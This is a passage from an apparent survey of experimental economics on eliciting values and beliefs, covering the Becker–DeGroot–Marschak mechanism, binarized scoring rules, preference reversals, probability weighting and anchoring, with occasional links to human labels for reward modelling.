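Sellers who expected to receive their own asking price would have asked too much in all six cases, so the low prices for the $3 card need another explanation. Every average in the table is within 7 cents of the number you get by starting at the card's value, going 40% of the way to the middle of the price range, and adding 10 cents. The averages would look like this if most people compromised between the card's value and the middle of the scale, but also if a large minority picked numbers more or less at random.

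### Why the range of prices matters

The economist Peter Bohm found in *The Becker–DeGroot–Marschak Mechanism is not Generally Incentive-Compatible in Practice* that the upper limit of the price range tended to influence the prices sellers stated. The proof gives no reason for this effect, and experimenters often tell participants that it is in their interest to state their true price. Bohm warned that studies with upper limits far above anything a real buyer would pay may have produced biased estimates.

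Many researchers concluded that the range of random prices changes what people want, at least for a moment. In that case, the mechanism would measure a preference it had helped to create. Mamadehussene and Sguera (2023) offer a less damaging explanation in *On the Reliability of the BDM Mechanism*: people need to make an effort to find out what something is worth to them, and the range affects whether that effort is worthwhile.

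Suppose someone knows only that a mug is worth between $4 and $8 to them. If nearly all the possible prices are below $4, they will want to buy at almost any of them, so they have little reason to go beyond a rough guess. If most prices fall between $4 and $8, they have a reason to work out the exact value. The same person can therefore give different answers under the two sets of prices, although each is their honest best estimate. Mamadehussene and Sguera report experimental evidence for this theory, and on their account the mechanism remains incentive-compatible.

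The theory is plausible for mugs but can't explain the card experiments. A card's value is printed in the instructions, so people have no preference to discover. Yet raising the top price from $4 to $6 increased the average asking price by more than 40 cents for both cards. The price range might instead affect how much effort people put into understanding the rule, or the top price might act as an anchor, a number that pulls answers towards it.

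### Does paying more help?

Drichoutis and colleagues designed their experiment mainly to test whether payment affects accuracy. Some participants were certain to receive what they earned from their decisions. Others had a 50%, 1% or 0.2% chance of receiving it, and a final group knew that their decisions were hypothetical. The researchers also varied whether they paid for one task or all six. Neither variation had a detectable effect on accuracy. The average error was 51% of the card's value when payment was certain and 55% when the task was hypothetical. The researchers conclude that experimenters should worry less about incentive compatibility and more about choice architecture, meaning how they present the options.

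The first half of that advice goes beyond the evidence, because the incentive was tiny even when payment was certain. With a top price of $4, asking $1.50 for the $1 card costs 3 cents on average, or half a cent when only one task in six counts. The experiment therefore compared an incentive of a few cents at most with no incentive. It provides little evidence of how people would respond if a wrong answer cost them several dollars, but good evidence that the random-price mechanism does not produce accurate answers at the stakes researchers commonly use online.

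A second experiment replaced the random price with an auction. Four people each asked a price for their card, and the person with the lowest asking price sold at the second-lowest price. Asking the card's true value is again the best strategy, because a seller's own asking price never sets the price they receive. This time 20% of asking prices were exactly right and 43% were within a tenth of the card's value. On average, sellers asked 16 cents too little, whereas the random-price participants had asked 29 cents too much. Competing with other people may be easier to understand than playing against a random draw. However, the researchers ran the two experiments separately and used partly different card values, so the auction may not explain all of the improvement. Real money made no difference here either.

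### Rewarding accurate beliefs

Researchers need a different kind of reward to elicit beliefs. Suppose a computer selects a red or a blue urn at random, and a researcher asks a participant how likely it is that the urn is red. An older method, the quadratic scoring rule, pays a sum that falls with the square of the error. Honest answers are best for people who care only about their average winnings, but risk-averse people do better by moving their answers towards 50%, which makes their pay depend less on the outcome.

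Tanjim Hossain and Ryo Okui's binarized scoring rule, published in 2013, deals with this by paying in chances of winning a fixed prize, like the lottery tickets that economists use to neutralise risk aversion. A participant who reports a probability q for red wins the prize with probability 1 − (1 − q)² if the urn is red, and 1 − q² if it is blue. If they really believe that red has probability π, their overall chance of winning is

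π[1 − (1 − q)²] + (1 − π)[1 − q²] = 1 − π(1 − π) − (q − π)²

The report affects only the last term, which is zero when q equals π and otherwise lowers the chance of winning. So anyone who wants the best chance of the prize should tell the truth, however they feel about risk. The table shows this for a participant who believes red is 80% likely, using the chances of winning that Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) gave their participants in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*.

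| Reported chance of red | Chance of prize if red | Chance of prize if blue | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| 90% | 99% | 19% | 83% |
| 80% | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 70% | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 60% | 84% | 64% | 80% |
| 50% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

An experimenter can run this rule without mentioning squares. The computer draws two random numbers between 0 and 1. If the urn is red, the participant wins when their report is above the smaller number, and if it is blue, they win when their report is below the larger one.

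This rule also penalizes small errors lightly. A report that is 10 percentage points off lowers the chance of winning by 1 percentage point, which is worth 8 cents if the prize is $8.

### When details of the reward make answers worse

Danz and colleagues tested the rule on students at the University of Pittsburgh, with about 60 in each group. In each of ten rounds, the computer selected one of two urns, and the students guessed three times how likely it was to be the red one. They made the first guess before seeing any evidence, so they only had to repeat the probability they had just seen on the screen, such as an 8 in 10 chance of red. The prize was $8, and the researchers paid for one guess in each of two rounds.

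Every student heard that reporting their most accurate guess would give them the best chance of winning. The groups differed in what else they learned about the reward. One group received the full details, including the exact chances of winning for any report they considered. A second group received these details and a calculator that worked out the overall chance. A third learned only how the two random numbers decided the prize. The last group received no further information.

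| Information about the reward | Wrong reports | Wrong reports when the chance wasn't 50% | Of all reports in the previous column's rounds, shifted towards 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full details | 41.5% | 52.8% | 28.3% |
| Full details and calculator | 32.5% | 39.8% | 16.9% |
| Description of the draw | 24.5% | 27.8% | 10.8% |
| Advice only | 21.7% | 20.3% | 5.8% |

Students who knew exactly how the reward worked made almost twice as many errors as those who knew only that honesty was best. Only 15% of the first group gave the right number in all ten rounds, compared with 50% of the second. The first group's wrong reports were off by 17 percentage points on average. In a questionnaire afterwards, 70% of that group agreed that they had always reported their most accurate guess.

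The details probably mislead people because they make a harmful change look attractive. A student who knows that red is 80% likely can lower their report to 70%. Their chance of winning then rises by 15 points if the urn is blue and falls by only 5 points if it is red. But red is four times as likely as blue, so on average they lose 4 points and gain 3. Some students also noticed that reporting 50% gave them a 75% chance of the prize whichever urn came up, and one who described themselves as risk-averse mostly reported 50%. Across all the students, though, measured attitudes to risk did not predict who gave wrong reports.

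The pattern held after the first guess, when students saw balls drawn from the chosen urn and revised their estimates, a task most people find hard. Where the correct answer was neither extreme nor close to 50%, 11.6% of the full-details group answered exactly 50%, compared with 2.9% of the advice-only group.

Danz and colleagues also showed that such errors could change a study's conclusions. They repeated a well-known experiment on gender and competition, in which men had been more confident than women of winning a tournament. Among students who did not see the payoff details, men rated their chance of coming first 15 points higher than women did, after allowing for performance. Among those who saw the details, the gap was 4 points and no longer significant. This is a useful warning, but the evidence is weak because the groups had only 74 and 68 people. The difference between the two gaps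 has a p-value of about 0.16, calculated from the published standard errors, so it could easily be due to chance.

The main result is better supported. Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa (2025), in *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, confirmed that reports lean towards the centre and found that this result survived further checks. They only reanalysed the original data, so their report rules out a fluke of the statistical method but not a peculiarity of the Pittsburgh students. However, Danz and colleagues found a similar effect with the older quadratic rule. In an online experiment with 60 people per group, 39.2% of reports were wrong when participants knew the details and 25.6% when they didn't.

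### Two ways to test a mechanism

From these results, Danz and colleagues derive two minimum conditions for behavioural incentive compatibility, or truthfulness in practice. First, telling people more about the incentives should make them more truthful. Second, when people see only the rewards and choose among them, most should pick the one that is best according to the theory.

The comparison between full details and advice tests only the first condition, which the binarized scoring rule fails. To test the second, the researchers removed the question about beliefs. They showed 162 people a list of 11 pairs of lottery tickets, each with one red and one blue ticket, and told them the chance that the red ticket would count. The pairs offered the same chances of winning as the scoring rule does. When red had a 20% chance of counting, 51% of people chose a pair too close to the centre and another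 20% chose one too extreme, so at most about 30% chose the best pair. When red had a 30% chance, at most 43% did.

This second test rules out some excuses for the mechanism, because nobody had to form a belief, understand a question about probability or decide whether to be honest. People did not prefer the supposedly best reward. They also had no advice about which pair to choose, which makes the test harsher than a normal experiment.

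In a later review, *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2024) sort existing experiments into the same two groups. Indirect tests examine how people behave within a mechanism, and direct tests examine how they respond to its incentives alone. The card experiments are indirect tests, because the researchers knew the right answer and watched what people said. Danz and colleagues conclude that the most popular ways of eliciting beliefs fail, and that the incentives discourage truthful answers.

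### Asking without paying

If the incentives don't help, researchers could save money by asking without them. *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online* (Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, 2026) compared unpaid questions with two incentive-compatible methods, using probabilities whose correct values the researchers knew. The two methods were the binarized scoring rule and a version of the random-price mechanism that draws a chance of winning instead of a price. In the random-price version, if a participant's stated probability is higher than the drawn chance, they win if the event happens. If their stated probability is not higher, they win with the drawn chance.

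Both methods took participants more time and effort than the unpaid question. The scoring rule also produced systematically larger errors, and the random-price method reduced accuracy too, but by less. According to *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, a summary of the study by the research centre that published it, people who were good with probabilities made fewer errors under the random-price method, while the scoring rule did badly at every level of skill. People who found the random-price method harder often put in more effort and became more accurate as a result.

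Other evidence favours paying. Trautmann and van de Kuilen (2015), in *Belief Elicitation*, asked participants in a simple two-player game what they expected the other player to do. They found no differences among five incentive-compatible methods, but paid beliefs predicted the participants' own behaviour better than unpaid ones did. Players in that game had to predict someone else's behaviour, whereas participants in the urn experiments sometimes had to repeat a number from the screen. Payment can only add effort where effort is missing, so it can help more when a question takes some thought. This fits the dot-counting experiment by Calford and Chakraborty, in which people were far more accurate when they knew that the answer would count.

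### Instructions, practice and advice

Better instructions did not fully solve the problem in the Pittsburgh experiment. Some students had a calculator where they could enter any belief and see that honesty gave the best odds. It removed the lean towards the centre. It also cut wrong reports from 52.8% to 39.8% in rounds where the chance wasn't 50%, although this reduction narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.056). Students with the calculator still made more errors than those who knew nothing about the payoffs. Danz and colleagues estimate that failing to combine the two chances accounts for about a quarter of the errors in the full-details group, other features of the reward for 37%, and the task itself for the remaining 38%. These shares are rough because each group had 60 students.

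Practice has mixed results. The economics students in James's experiment became almost perfect with practice in one version of the task but barely improved in another. The Pittsburgh students with full details made as many errors in the last rounds as in the first. Another group of 60 students started with only advice but learned after each round what chance of winning their reports had earned. Their share of wrong reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two.

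Feedback made these students less accurate, but mostly by moving their reports towards the extremes. By the last two rounds, when the chance wasn't 50%, 27.5% of their reports had moved towards the nearer extreme and only 8.7% towards the centre. Perhaps the students noticed that confident reports earned more whenever the likelier urn came up, which is most of the time. Danz and colleagues treat the result as confirmation that learning about the incentives pulls reports towards the centre, but their figures only partly support that.

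Simply telling people that honesty pays looks more promising, since the group given only that advice did best. But every group in the main experiment received the advice, so the results show that adding details can undermine it but not how much it helps by itself. Bohm's findings are also a reason for caution, because the price range influenced sellers despite the experimenters' assurances.

Withholding the payoff details is the remaining option, and Danz and colleagues are uneasy about it. Economists pay participants to motivate honest answers, but people can't respond to incentives they don't know. The advice-only students may have been accurate because they trusted the experimenter or found it natural to repeat a number they had just read. The experiment had no unpaid group to show whether the $8 prize mattered. Participants don't seem to mind the secrecy, at least in a session of about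 an hour. The researchers offered to explain the payment rule afterwards, and only one of 60 students asked. Describing the two random draws without listing the chances of winning is a reasonable compromise. It discloses the procedure and produced only slightly more errors than advice alone, a difference that could be chance. People who do the same task for months would probably learn the payoffs from their earnings, as the students with feedback began to do within a few rounds.

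Danz and colleagues also suggest asking for less precise answers, so that a mistake lowers the chance of winning by more. A researcher could ask which urn is more likely and pay the prize for a correct guess. Someone who believes that red is 80% likely would then expect to win 80% of the time by saying red and 20% of the time by saying blue. The wrong answer lowers the chance of winning by 60 percentage points, whereas a 10-point error under the binarized scoring rule lowers it by 1. But the researcher can't tell a person who is 60% sure from one who is 95% sure, and the incentive is still weak when the choice is close. For someone who is 52% sure, picking the wrong urn lowers the chance by only 4 points. Labels that record which of two responses is better are already this coarse, but usually nothing happens afterwards to show which label was right.

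## Do lottery choices reveal a person's own utility?

Even when someone understands a payment rule and wants to answer honestly, their answers reveal a utility only if their values stay the same when the researcher asks about them differently. Someone who values one bet more than another should choose it in a direct comparison and also put a higher price on it. Since 1971, experimenters have found that many people choose one bet but put the higher price on the other.

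### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) paired bets with nearly equal average payouts. In one pair, the safer bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The long shot gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Participants chose one bet from each pair and later priced each bet separately. Many chose the safer bet but priced the long shot higher, a pattern economists call preference reversal.

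| Participants | Price requested | Stakes | Chose the safer bet: share pricing the long shot higher | Chose the long shot: share pricing the safer bet higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 173 | Lowest selling price | Hypothetical | 83% | 6% |
| 66 | Highest buying price | Hypothetical | 51% | 27% |
| 14 | Lowest selling price | Real | 56% | 11% |

In the first experiment, selling prices for long shots averaged $3.56 above the bets' expected value, while prices for safer bets averaged 7 cents below it. Participants also rated how strongly they preferred the bet they chose. These ratings were as high when participants later reversed their preference as when they didn't, so the reversals don't seem to have happened because participants found the two bets equally good.

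Most of the 14 students in the third experiment reversed their preferences at least once, even though the procedure encouraged care. They made each choice and stated each price three times, and the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers before the final, binding one. They set their prices under the random-price mechanism, after a long explanation of why honesty was the best strategy and up to 12 practice rounds.

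Lichtenstein and Slovic also tested whether random mistakes could explain the results. They assumed that the same share of people, p, truly preferred the safer bet in both tasks, and that people made mistakes at one rate when choosing and another when pricing. To fit the three experiments, p × (1 − p) would have to be 0.295, 0.315 and 0.270. But p × (1 − p) can't exceed 0.25, so the model can't fit any of the three experiments.

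They proposed instead that people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting downwards, but not far enough. This insufficient adjustment barely affects the price of a 99% chance of $4 but greatly inflates the price of a 33% chance of $16. People choosing directly between two bets have no such starting point. In the second experiment, which used 49 pairs, a larger prize on the long shot raised its price relative to the safer bet but had no effect on how often people chose it. The size of the possible losses affected choices but not prices. One student defended a price because it was less than half the prize, then admitted forgetting that the chance of winning was only 7 in 36.

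A reversal can cost money. Suppose someone prices the long shot at $7 and the safer bet at $4 but would rather have the safer bet. An experimenter can sell them the long shot for $7, swap it for the safer bet and buy that back for $4. The person is now $3 poorer, owns neither bet and could make the same trades again. Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed 11 of the 14 students about their reversals. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three changed one only after seeing this trick. The other two insisted that their answers reflected how they felt.

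The economists Grether and Plott (1979), in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, set out to discredit the psychologists' result as it applied to economics. They compared a group who made hypothetical decisions with a group who could win or lose real money. Payment did not remove the effect. After choosing the safer bet, participants put a higher price on the long shot 56% of the time in the hypothetical group and 70% of the time in the paid group.

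Experience in a market may do more to reduce reversals. Collins and James (2015) credit James Cox and Grether with reducing them in a 1996 experiment where people priced bets in a repeated auction with immediate feedback. After five rounds, people's bids generally agreed with their choices. Raters who never learn what their labels led to don't get this kind of feedback.

### Inferring prices from repeated choices

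Reversals could mean that people's choices are cyclical (A over B, B over C, but C over A), or that choosing and pricing measure different things. To separate these explanations, Loomes and Pogrebna (2017), in *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, had 184 participants value the same two bets in two ways. The safer bet offered an 80% chance of £12, and the long shot a 25% chance of £50. Participants chose between each bet and sure amounts from £4 to £11, four times per amount, with other questions in between. The sure amount that a person chose about half the time gave one estimate of the bet's value. Participants also priced each bet four times by moving a slider, under the random-price mechanism. Finally, they chose between the two bets eight times.

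| | Safer bet | Long shot |
|---|---|---|
| Average value inferred from choices | £8.18 | £6.55 |
| Average stated price | £8.87 | £18.32 |

Only 13 people valued one bet more but usually chose the other when Loomes and Pogrebna inferred the values from choices, compared with 118 when they used stated prices. Under both methods, all but one of these people reversed in the usual direction. Eighty-five people stated a price above £12 for the long shot but chose the safer bet all eight times, even though it could never pay more than £12.

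The sure amounts in the choice method stopped at £11, which probably lowered the average value of the long shot, but not by enough to close the gap, since people preferred the long shot to £11 only 15% of the time. The slider started at zero for every bet, so its starting position can't explain the high prices either. Choices between bets and money therefore look fairly coherent, but people seem to think differently when asked for a price. This is moderately good news for reward modelling, which relies mostly on choices, but worse news for methods that ask people to state strength of preference as a number.

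### Different measures of risk in the same people

Reversals involve two ways of valuing the same bet, but researchers have also compared different tests of a person's general attitude to risk. In *The risk elicitation puzzle*, Pedroni, Frey and colleagues (2017) gave 1,507 people six tests with real money at stake. These included Holt and Laury's list, other lottery choices, a game in which people inflate a virtual balloon that may burst, and a card game.

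The share of people taking more risk than a risk-neutral person ranged from zero in the balloon game to 79% in the card game. Only 13% fell on the same side of neutrality in all six tests, roughly what chance would produce given how much risk each test encouraged overall. People's order from most to least risk-taking also varied between tests. The rank correlations were only 0.06 to 0.34, where 1 means that two tests put everyone in the same order and 0 means that the orders were unrelated.

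The same data gave a more encouraging result when the researchers added other measures. In *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017) analysed 39 measures, including questions about people's willingness to take risks and how often they took them. They found a general factor, a tendency that runs through many of the measures. According to a summary from the University of Basel, this factor accounted for 61% of the variation the statistical model explained and was highly reliable over six months. But the behavioural tests agreed poorly with the other measures and with one another.

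People may have a stable attitude to risk that lottery choices capture badly, or their self-descriptions may agree with one another because they repeat the same opinion of themselves. Either way, these results give little support for estimating someone's risk aversion from a single list and applying the estimate elsewhere.

### How much of the disagreement is noise?

Riedl (2023) quotes a 2014 review in which the economist Daniel Friedman and colleagues asked "whether the failure to find stable results is the result". Others think the trouble is partly statistical. If a test puts people in a somewhat random order, it can't agree closely with any other test, even one that measures exactly the same trait. When errors in the two tests are unrelated,

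observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

where reliability is the share of the variation between people that isn't random error.

In 2019, Ben Gillen, Erik Snowberg and Leeat Yariv proposed measuring the same thing at least twice and using each answer to correct for the error in the other. When they applied this method to surveys of students at Caltech, the results of three classic experiments changed substantially. They argue that researchers may mistake noise for a new psychological phenomenon.

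In *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025) combined data on 358 measures of risk preference from 579,114 people. The average reliability was 0.25 for behavioural tests and 0.61 for questions about willingness to take risks. Behavioural tests had an average correlation of 0.20 with one another. Correcting for measurement error, by dividing 0.20 by √(0.25 × 0.25), raises this to 0.8, so the tests could be measuring nearly the same thing with a lot of error. But their correlation with the questions was about 0.1 at most, and the same correction raises that only to about 0.26.

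These are rough calculations from averages, and Bagaïni and colleagues draw a different conclusion. In their analysis, reliability explained less than 1% of the variation in how well pairs of measures agreed. But that analysis pooled all kinds of measures, so unreliability could still account for much of the disagreement among behavioural tests. Pedroni and colleagues provide stronger evidence against this explanation, because their results barely changed when they corrected their data for measurement error.

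Repeating a question also can't remove an error that people make every time. Loomes and Pogrebna's participants priced the long shot four times, and averaging four inflated prices reduces random variation but still gives an inflated price.

### Probability weighting

Some systematic departures from expected utility may be part of how people evaluate risk. In experiments, people often act as if small chances were larger than they are and large chances smaller. They may pay more than $5 for a 5% chance of $100, but accept much less than $95 in place of a 95% chance of it. In 1992, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described this with a weighting function, which replaces each probability p with a decision weight w(p):

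w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

If γ is 1, the weight equals the probability. Tversky and Kahneman estimated γ at 0.61 for gains. The standard gamble takes a person's break-even chance p as the utility of the middle outcome. But if the person weights probabilities this way, the lottery at that chance is worth w(p), so the middle outcome also has utility w(p).

| Stated break-even chance | Utility without weighting | Utility with γ = 0.61 |
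|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| 20% | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| 99% | 0.99 | 0.91 |

The rater in the rental contract example would accept at most a 10% risk of a wrong answer to avoid a padded one. This gives the padded answer a utility of 0.90 without weighting and 0.71 with it. A chatbot that gives the best answer 80% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time has an average utility of 0.80. A chatbot that always pads its answers therefore ranks higher without weighting and lower with it, although both calculations use the same response from the rater.

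The rater would turn down the 80% gamble, since their break-even chance is 90%. So a developer who wants to respect the rater's attitude to risk should choose the padded chatbot, even if the weighting theory is right. But if weighting is a mistake in handling probabilities, the rater might choose the other chatbot on reflection.

### Similar patterns without any risk

Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, tested whether the usual patterns appear without risk. Participants valued lotteries, such as a 10% chance of $25, and riskless versions that Oprea called mirrors. The mirror of that lottery paid 10% of $25, or $2.50, for certain, but was described in a way that took some work to value. A mirror's worth doesn't depend on attitudes to risk, and there are no probabilities to distort.

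Participants nevertheless valued mirrors much as they valued lotteries, overvaluing mirrors of small chances and undervaluing mirrors of large ones. Oprea also found apparent loss aversion (a tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains) in mirrors that couldn't produce a loss. People who showed these patterns strongly for mirrors tended to show them strongly for lotteries. Oprea concluded that much of what economists had taken for risk preferences consists of mistakes people make when something is hard to value.

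Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment*, reanalysed the data and attributed the pattern to a confusing experiment. Three quarters of the participants made at least one error on the comprehension questions. These people also valued clearly better options below worse ones 5 to 10 times as often as participants in earlier studies. Among the quarter who made no errors, the median valuations of mirrors did not show the pattern. Simonsohn also reported this result on the blog Data Colada.

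Confusion can produce the pattern because participants valued each option by comparing it with a list of sure amounts. If the list runs from $0 to $25, people who answer at random will give an average value of $12.50, which is far too high for a 10% chance of $25 and far too low for a 90% chance. Even a modest number of random answers can therefore look like probability weighting. Sellers' prices in Drichoutis and colleagues' card experiment also drifted towards the middle of the range.

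In *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, Oprea (2025) answered that the effect vanished only because the critics looked at the median, and that it still appeared in the mean, even among people who made no comprehension errors. Oprea, in *Reply to Data Colada [125]*, added that mistakes about mirrors were about three times as likely to follow the classic pattern as to go in the opposite direction.

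Both sides can be right about the numbers. If most people work out that a mirror is worth $2.50 and a minority say $5, the median is correct and the mean is too high. The critics have shown that the typical participant who understood the task didn't treat mirrors like lotteries, which undermines the claim that the two are nearly equivalent. But people who pass every question may also find the arithmetic easy, so excluding everyone else may remove many of the people who find mirrors complex. The fairest conclusion is that complexity produces some of the classic pattern in some people, but this experiment can't measure how much. Mistakes about mirrors also don't prove that the same answers about lotteries are mistakes, since a person can both miscalculate a percentage and dislike risk.

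Later work hasn't settled which risky choices count as errors. Sprenger (2026) compared three methods that researchers use to identify choices people could improve on. The methods identified different choices and had conflicting implications for which risk preferences are legitimate.

In the rental example, the weighting function lowers the utility of the padded answer from 0.90 to 0.71. If the rater's stated chance has instead drifted towards the middle of the scale, the true figure is above 0.90, and the correction should be upwards.

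### Noise, weighting or construction

The simplest reading of the evidence is that people have a stable utility and make random errors when they report it. Reversals should then be about equally common in both directions, and different methods should agree once researchers average enough answers. Loomes and Pogrebna's data fit neither prediction. Almost all reversals went one way under both methods, and the two average values for the long shot were far apart. Random error explains the results from repeated choices, which produced only 13 reversals, better than those from stated prices, which produced 118. Defenders can reply that errors needn't be symmetrical, since people can overprice a long shot with a £50 prize by far more than a safer bet with a £12 prize. That could explain some reversals, but it is a strained explanation for the 85 people who priced the long shot above anything the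 safer bet could pay and never once chose it.

People might instead have stable preferences that don't follow expected utility theory, but Pedroni and colleagues' data show little sign of them. If each person had their own stable way of weighting probabilities and losses, a researcher who estimated it in one task could predict their behaviour in the next. Prospect theory, which includes Tversky and Kahneman's weighting function, does describe many groups well. In these data it best described 57% of participants, averaged over three tasks, compared with 26% for expected utility theory. But it was the best description in all three tasks for only 17%, and people's estimated weights in one task barely predicted their weights in another. The typical participant was loss-averse in the two lottery tasks but gave gains more weight than losses in the card game. Such estimates are noisy, so these results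 don't refute prospect theory.

According to the theory of constructed preferences, people don't have a ready-made value for most things and work one out when asked, and the form of the question affects which features they notice. Asking for a sum of money draws attention to the prize, while asking for a choice draws attention to the chance of winning something. The theory predicts that people will be consistent within one format but inconsistent across formats. Loomes and Pogrebna found this pattern. The rank correlation between people's prices for two different long shots was 0.92, but the correlation between their price for a long shot and the value inferred from their choices about it was only 0.17.

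This is the best evidence that people construct their preferences, and pure noise would be unlikely to produce it. The theory is weaker at predicting what people will notice in a new format. Constructed preferences also needn't be arbitrary, since most people's choices in that experiment formed a coherent order.

The right remedy for someone collecting labels depends on which explanation is correct. If the problem is noise, more labels help. If people weight probabilities in a stable way, a different formula helps. If the format shapes the preference, more labels in the same format only measure the format's influence more precisely, and someone has to decide which format to trust. Loomes and Pogrebna used choices as their baseline because most theories do, but declined to call them people's true preferences.

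## How far do anchors and wording move answers that carry real money?

If people work out a value only when someone asks for it, even an irrelevant number might anchor their answer. In 1974, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune, asked people whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African was above or below the number it landed on, and then asked for an estimate. Higher numbers led to higher estimates. People might be expected to know what they would pay for a bottle of wine better than they know a fact like that.

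### Two digits and the price of a keyboard

Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, showed 55 business students six products with an average shop price of about $70. Each student wrote down the last two digits of their US social security number. They then said whether they would buy each product for that many dollars, and stated the most they would pay for it. Either answer could lead to a real purchase, the second through the random-price mechanism.

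| Product | Average offer, lowest fifth of digits | Average offer, highest fifth of digits | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cordless trackball | $8.64 | $26.18 | 3.0 |
| Cordless keyboard | $16.09 | $55.64 | 3.5 |
| Average wine | $8.64 | $27.91 | 3.2 |
| Rare wine | $11.73 | $37.55 | 3.2 |
| Design book | $12.82 | $30.00 | 2.3 |
| Belgian chocolates | $9.55 | $20.64 | 2.2 |

The students still agreed on which products were better, with more than 95% valuing the keyboard above the trackball and the rare wine above the average one. Ariely and colleagues call this coherent arbitrariness, because the overall level of the prices is arbitrary but the differences between them make sense.

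They suggest that people start with a range of acceptable prices. Suppose a student would consider anything from $5 to $30 for the average wine and from $10 to $50 for the rare one, and her digits give a price of $25. That falls within both ranges, so she could accept or refuse it for either bottle. If she agrees to buy the average bottle for $25, the rare bottle must be worth more than that to her, and her later prices have to be consistent with that.

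### Orderly answers without a fixed value

The students might have half remembered what keyboards cost, so Ariely and colleagues also tested an unpleasant high-pitched sound, which has no market price. Ninety students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology listened to a sample, turned the first three digits of their social security number into a sum between $0 and $10, and said whether they would listen again for that much. They then stated the lowest payment they would accept for 100, 300 and 600 seconds of the sound, again under the random-price mechanism. Students with above-median digits asked for $5.76 on average, and the others $3.55.

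The order of the three sounds mattered too.

| Order | 100 seconds | 300 seconds | 600 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest first | $3.78 | $5.56 | $7.15 |
| Longest first | $2.01 | $3.65 | $5.16 |

Within each group, students asked for more money to listen to longer sounds. But students who started with the longest sound asked for less to endure 300 seconds than the other group asked for 100 seconds. A researcher with data from only one group would see a sensible relationship between price and duration, and might conclude that students had a stable price for annoyance.

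Consistent answers are therefore weak evidence of an underlying value. The economist Gary Becker observed in 1962 that even shoppers who picked at random from what they could afford would buy less of a product as its price rose. Agreement between people can also mislead. When Ariely and colleagues had groups of six to eight students bid against one another to hear the sound, bids within each group moved closer together over nine rounds, but groups that started with an anchor of $1 didn't converge with groups that started with 10 cents. Raters who have all seen the same misleading cue could likewise agree because of that cue.

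Anchors had less effect on direct comparisons. The 90 students also ranked the sound among annoyances such as missing a bus or buying spoiled milk, and neither their digits nor the order of the sounds detectably changed its rank. This is further evidence in favour of comparisons over numerical answers, but it comes from a single small study. Anchors can also move answers given in time rather than money. In another experiment, 59 people chose between drinking a mixture of vinegar and Gatorade and listening to the sound for various lengths of time. To avoid the drink, they would put up with 82 seconds of sound on average if their first question mentioned one minute, and 162 seconds if it mentioned three.

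### Smaller effects in later experiments

Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012) repeated the product experiment in a laboratory at the University of California, Los Angeles, and reported it in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*. Each participant's computer generated a random number from 0 to 99 to replace the social security digits, because some students in a pilot had worried about privacy. Three experiments, each with about 80 students, included a cordless keyboard among the products.

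| Experiment | Average price, lowest anchors | Average price, highest anchors |
|---|---|---|
| Ariely and colleagues, buying | $16 | $56 |
| Fudenberg and colleagues, buying | $31 | $28 |
| Fudenberg and colleagues, selling | $39 | $47 |
| Fudenberg and colleagues, selling, without an explanation of why honesty pays | $40 | $42 |

Across the three experiments and six products, only 2 of 18 correlations between anchor and price were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about one. A fourth experiment, in which 108 students priced six simple lotteries, found no significant effect for any lottery. For every product, however, sellers with the highest anchors asked for more on average than those with the lowest, so Fudenberg and colleagues still think the anchoring effect is real, but small.

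Zacharias Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated one of the sound experiments with 116 people. The high anchor raised prices by 29%, compared with 50% in the original, and the difference wasn't statistically significant.

*Anchoring in Economics* (Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, 2020) combined 53 studies of anchoring on prices. The average correlation between the anchor and the stated price was 0.27 (95% confidence interval 0.19 to 0.34), so the anchor accounts for about 7% of the variation in prices, compared with 27% for the keyboard in the 2003 experiment. The true average correlation may be lower, because small studies with small effects seem to be missing from the literature, although a formal test for this gap was not significant.

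The original experiment's result therefore looks unusually strong. Anchoring can still matter, because the studies' results differed far more than chance would explain, and some kinds of anchor had much larger effects than others.

### When the number seems to mean something

Li and colleagues grouped the studies by what participants could have made of the anchor.

| Type of anchor | Average correlation | 95% confidence interval | Studies |
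|---|---|---|---|
| Explicitly random, including social security digits | 0.21 | 0.14 to 0.27 | 23 |
| Fixed number with no explanation | 0.28 | 0.10 to 0.43 | 20 |
| Number with some relevance to the item, such as a price someone else paid | 0.42 | 0.33 to 0.50 | 10 |

A relevant number can be a good reason to change an answer. Someone who doesn't know what a hotel room is worth, for example, learns something from the listed price. It is harder to explain why a random number would have any effect.

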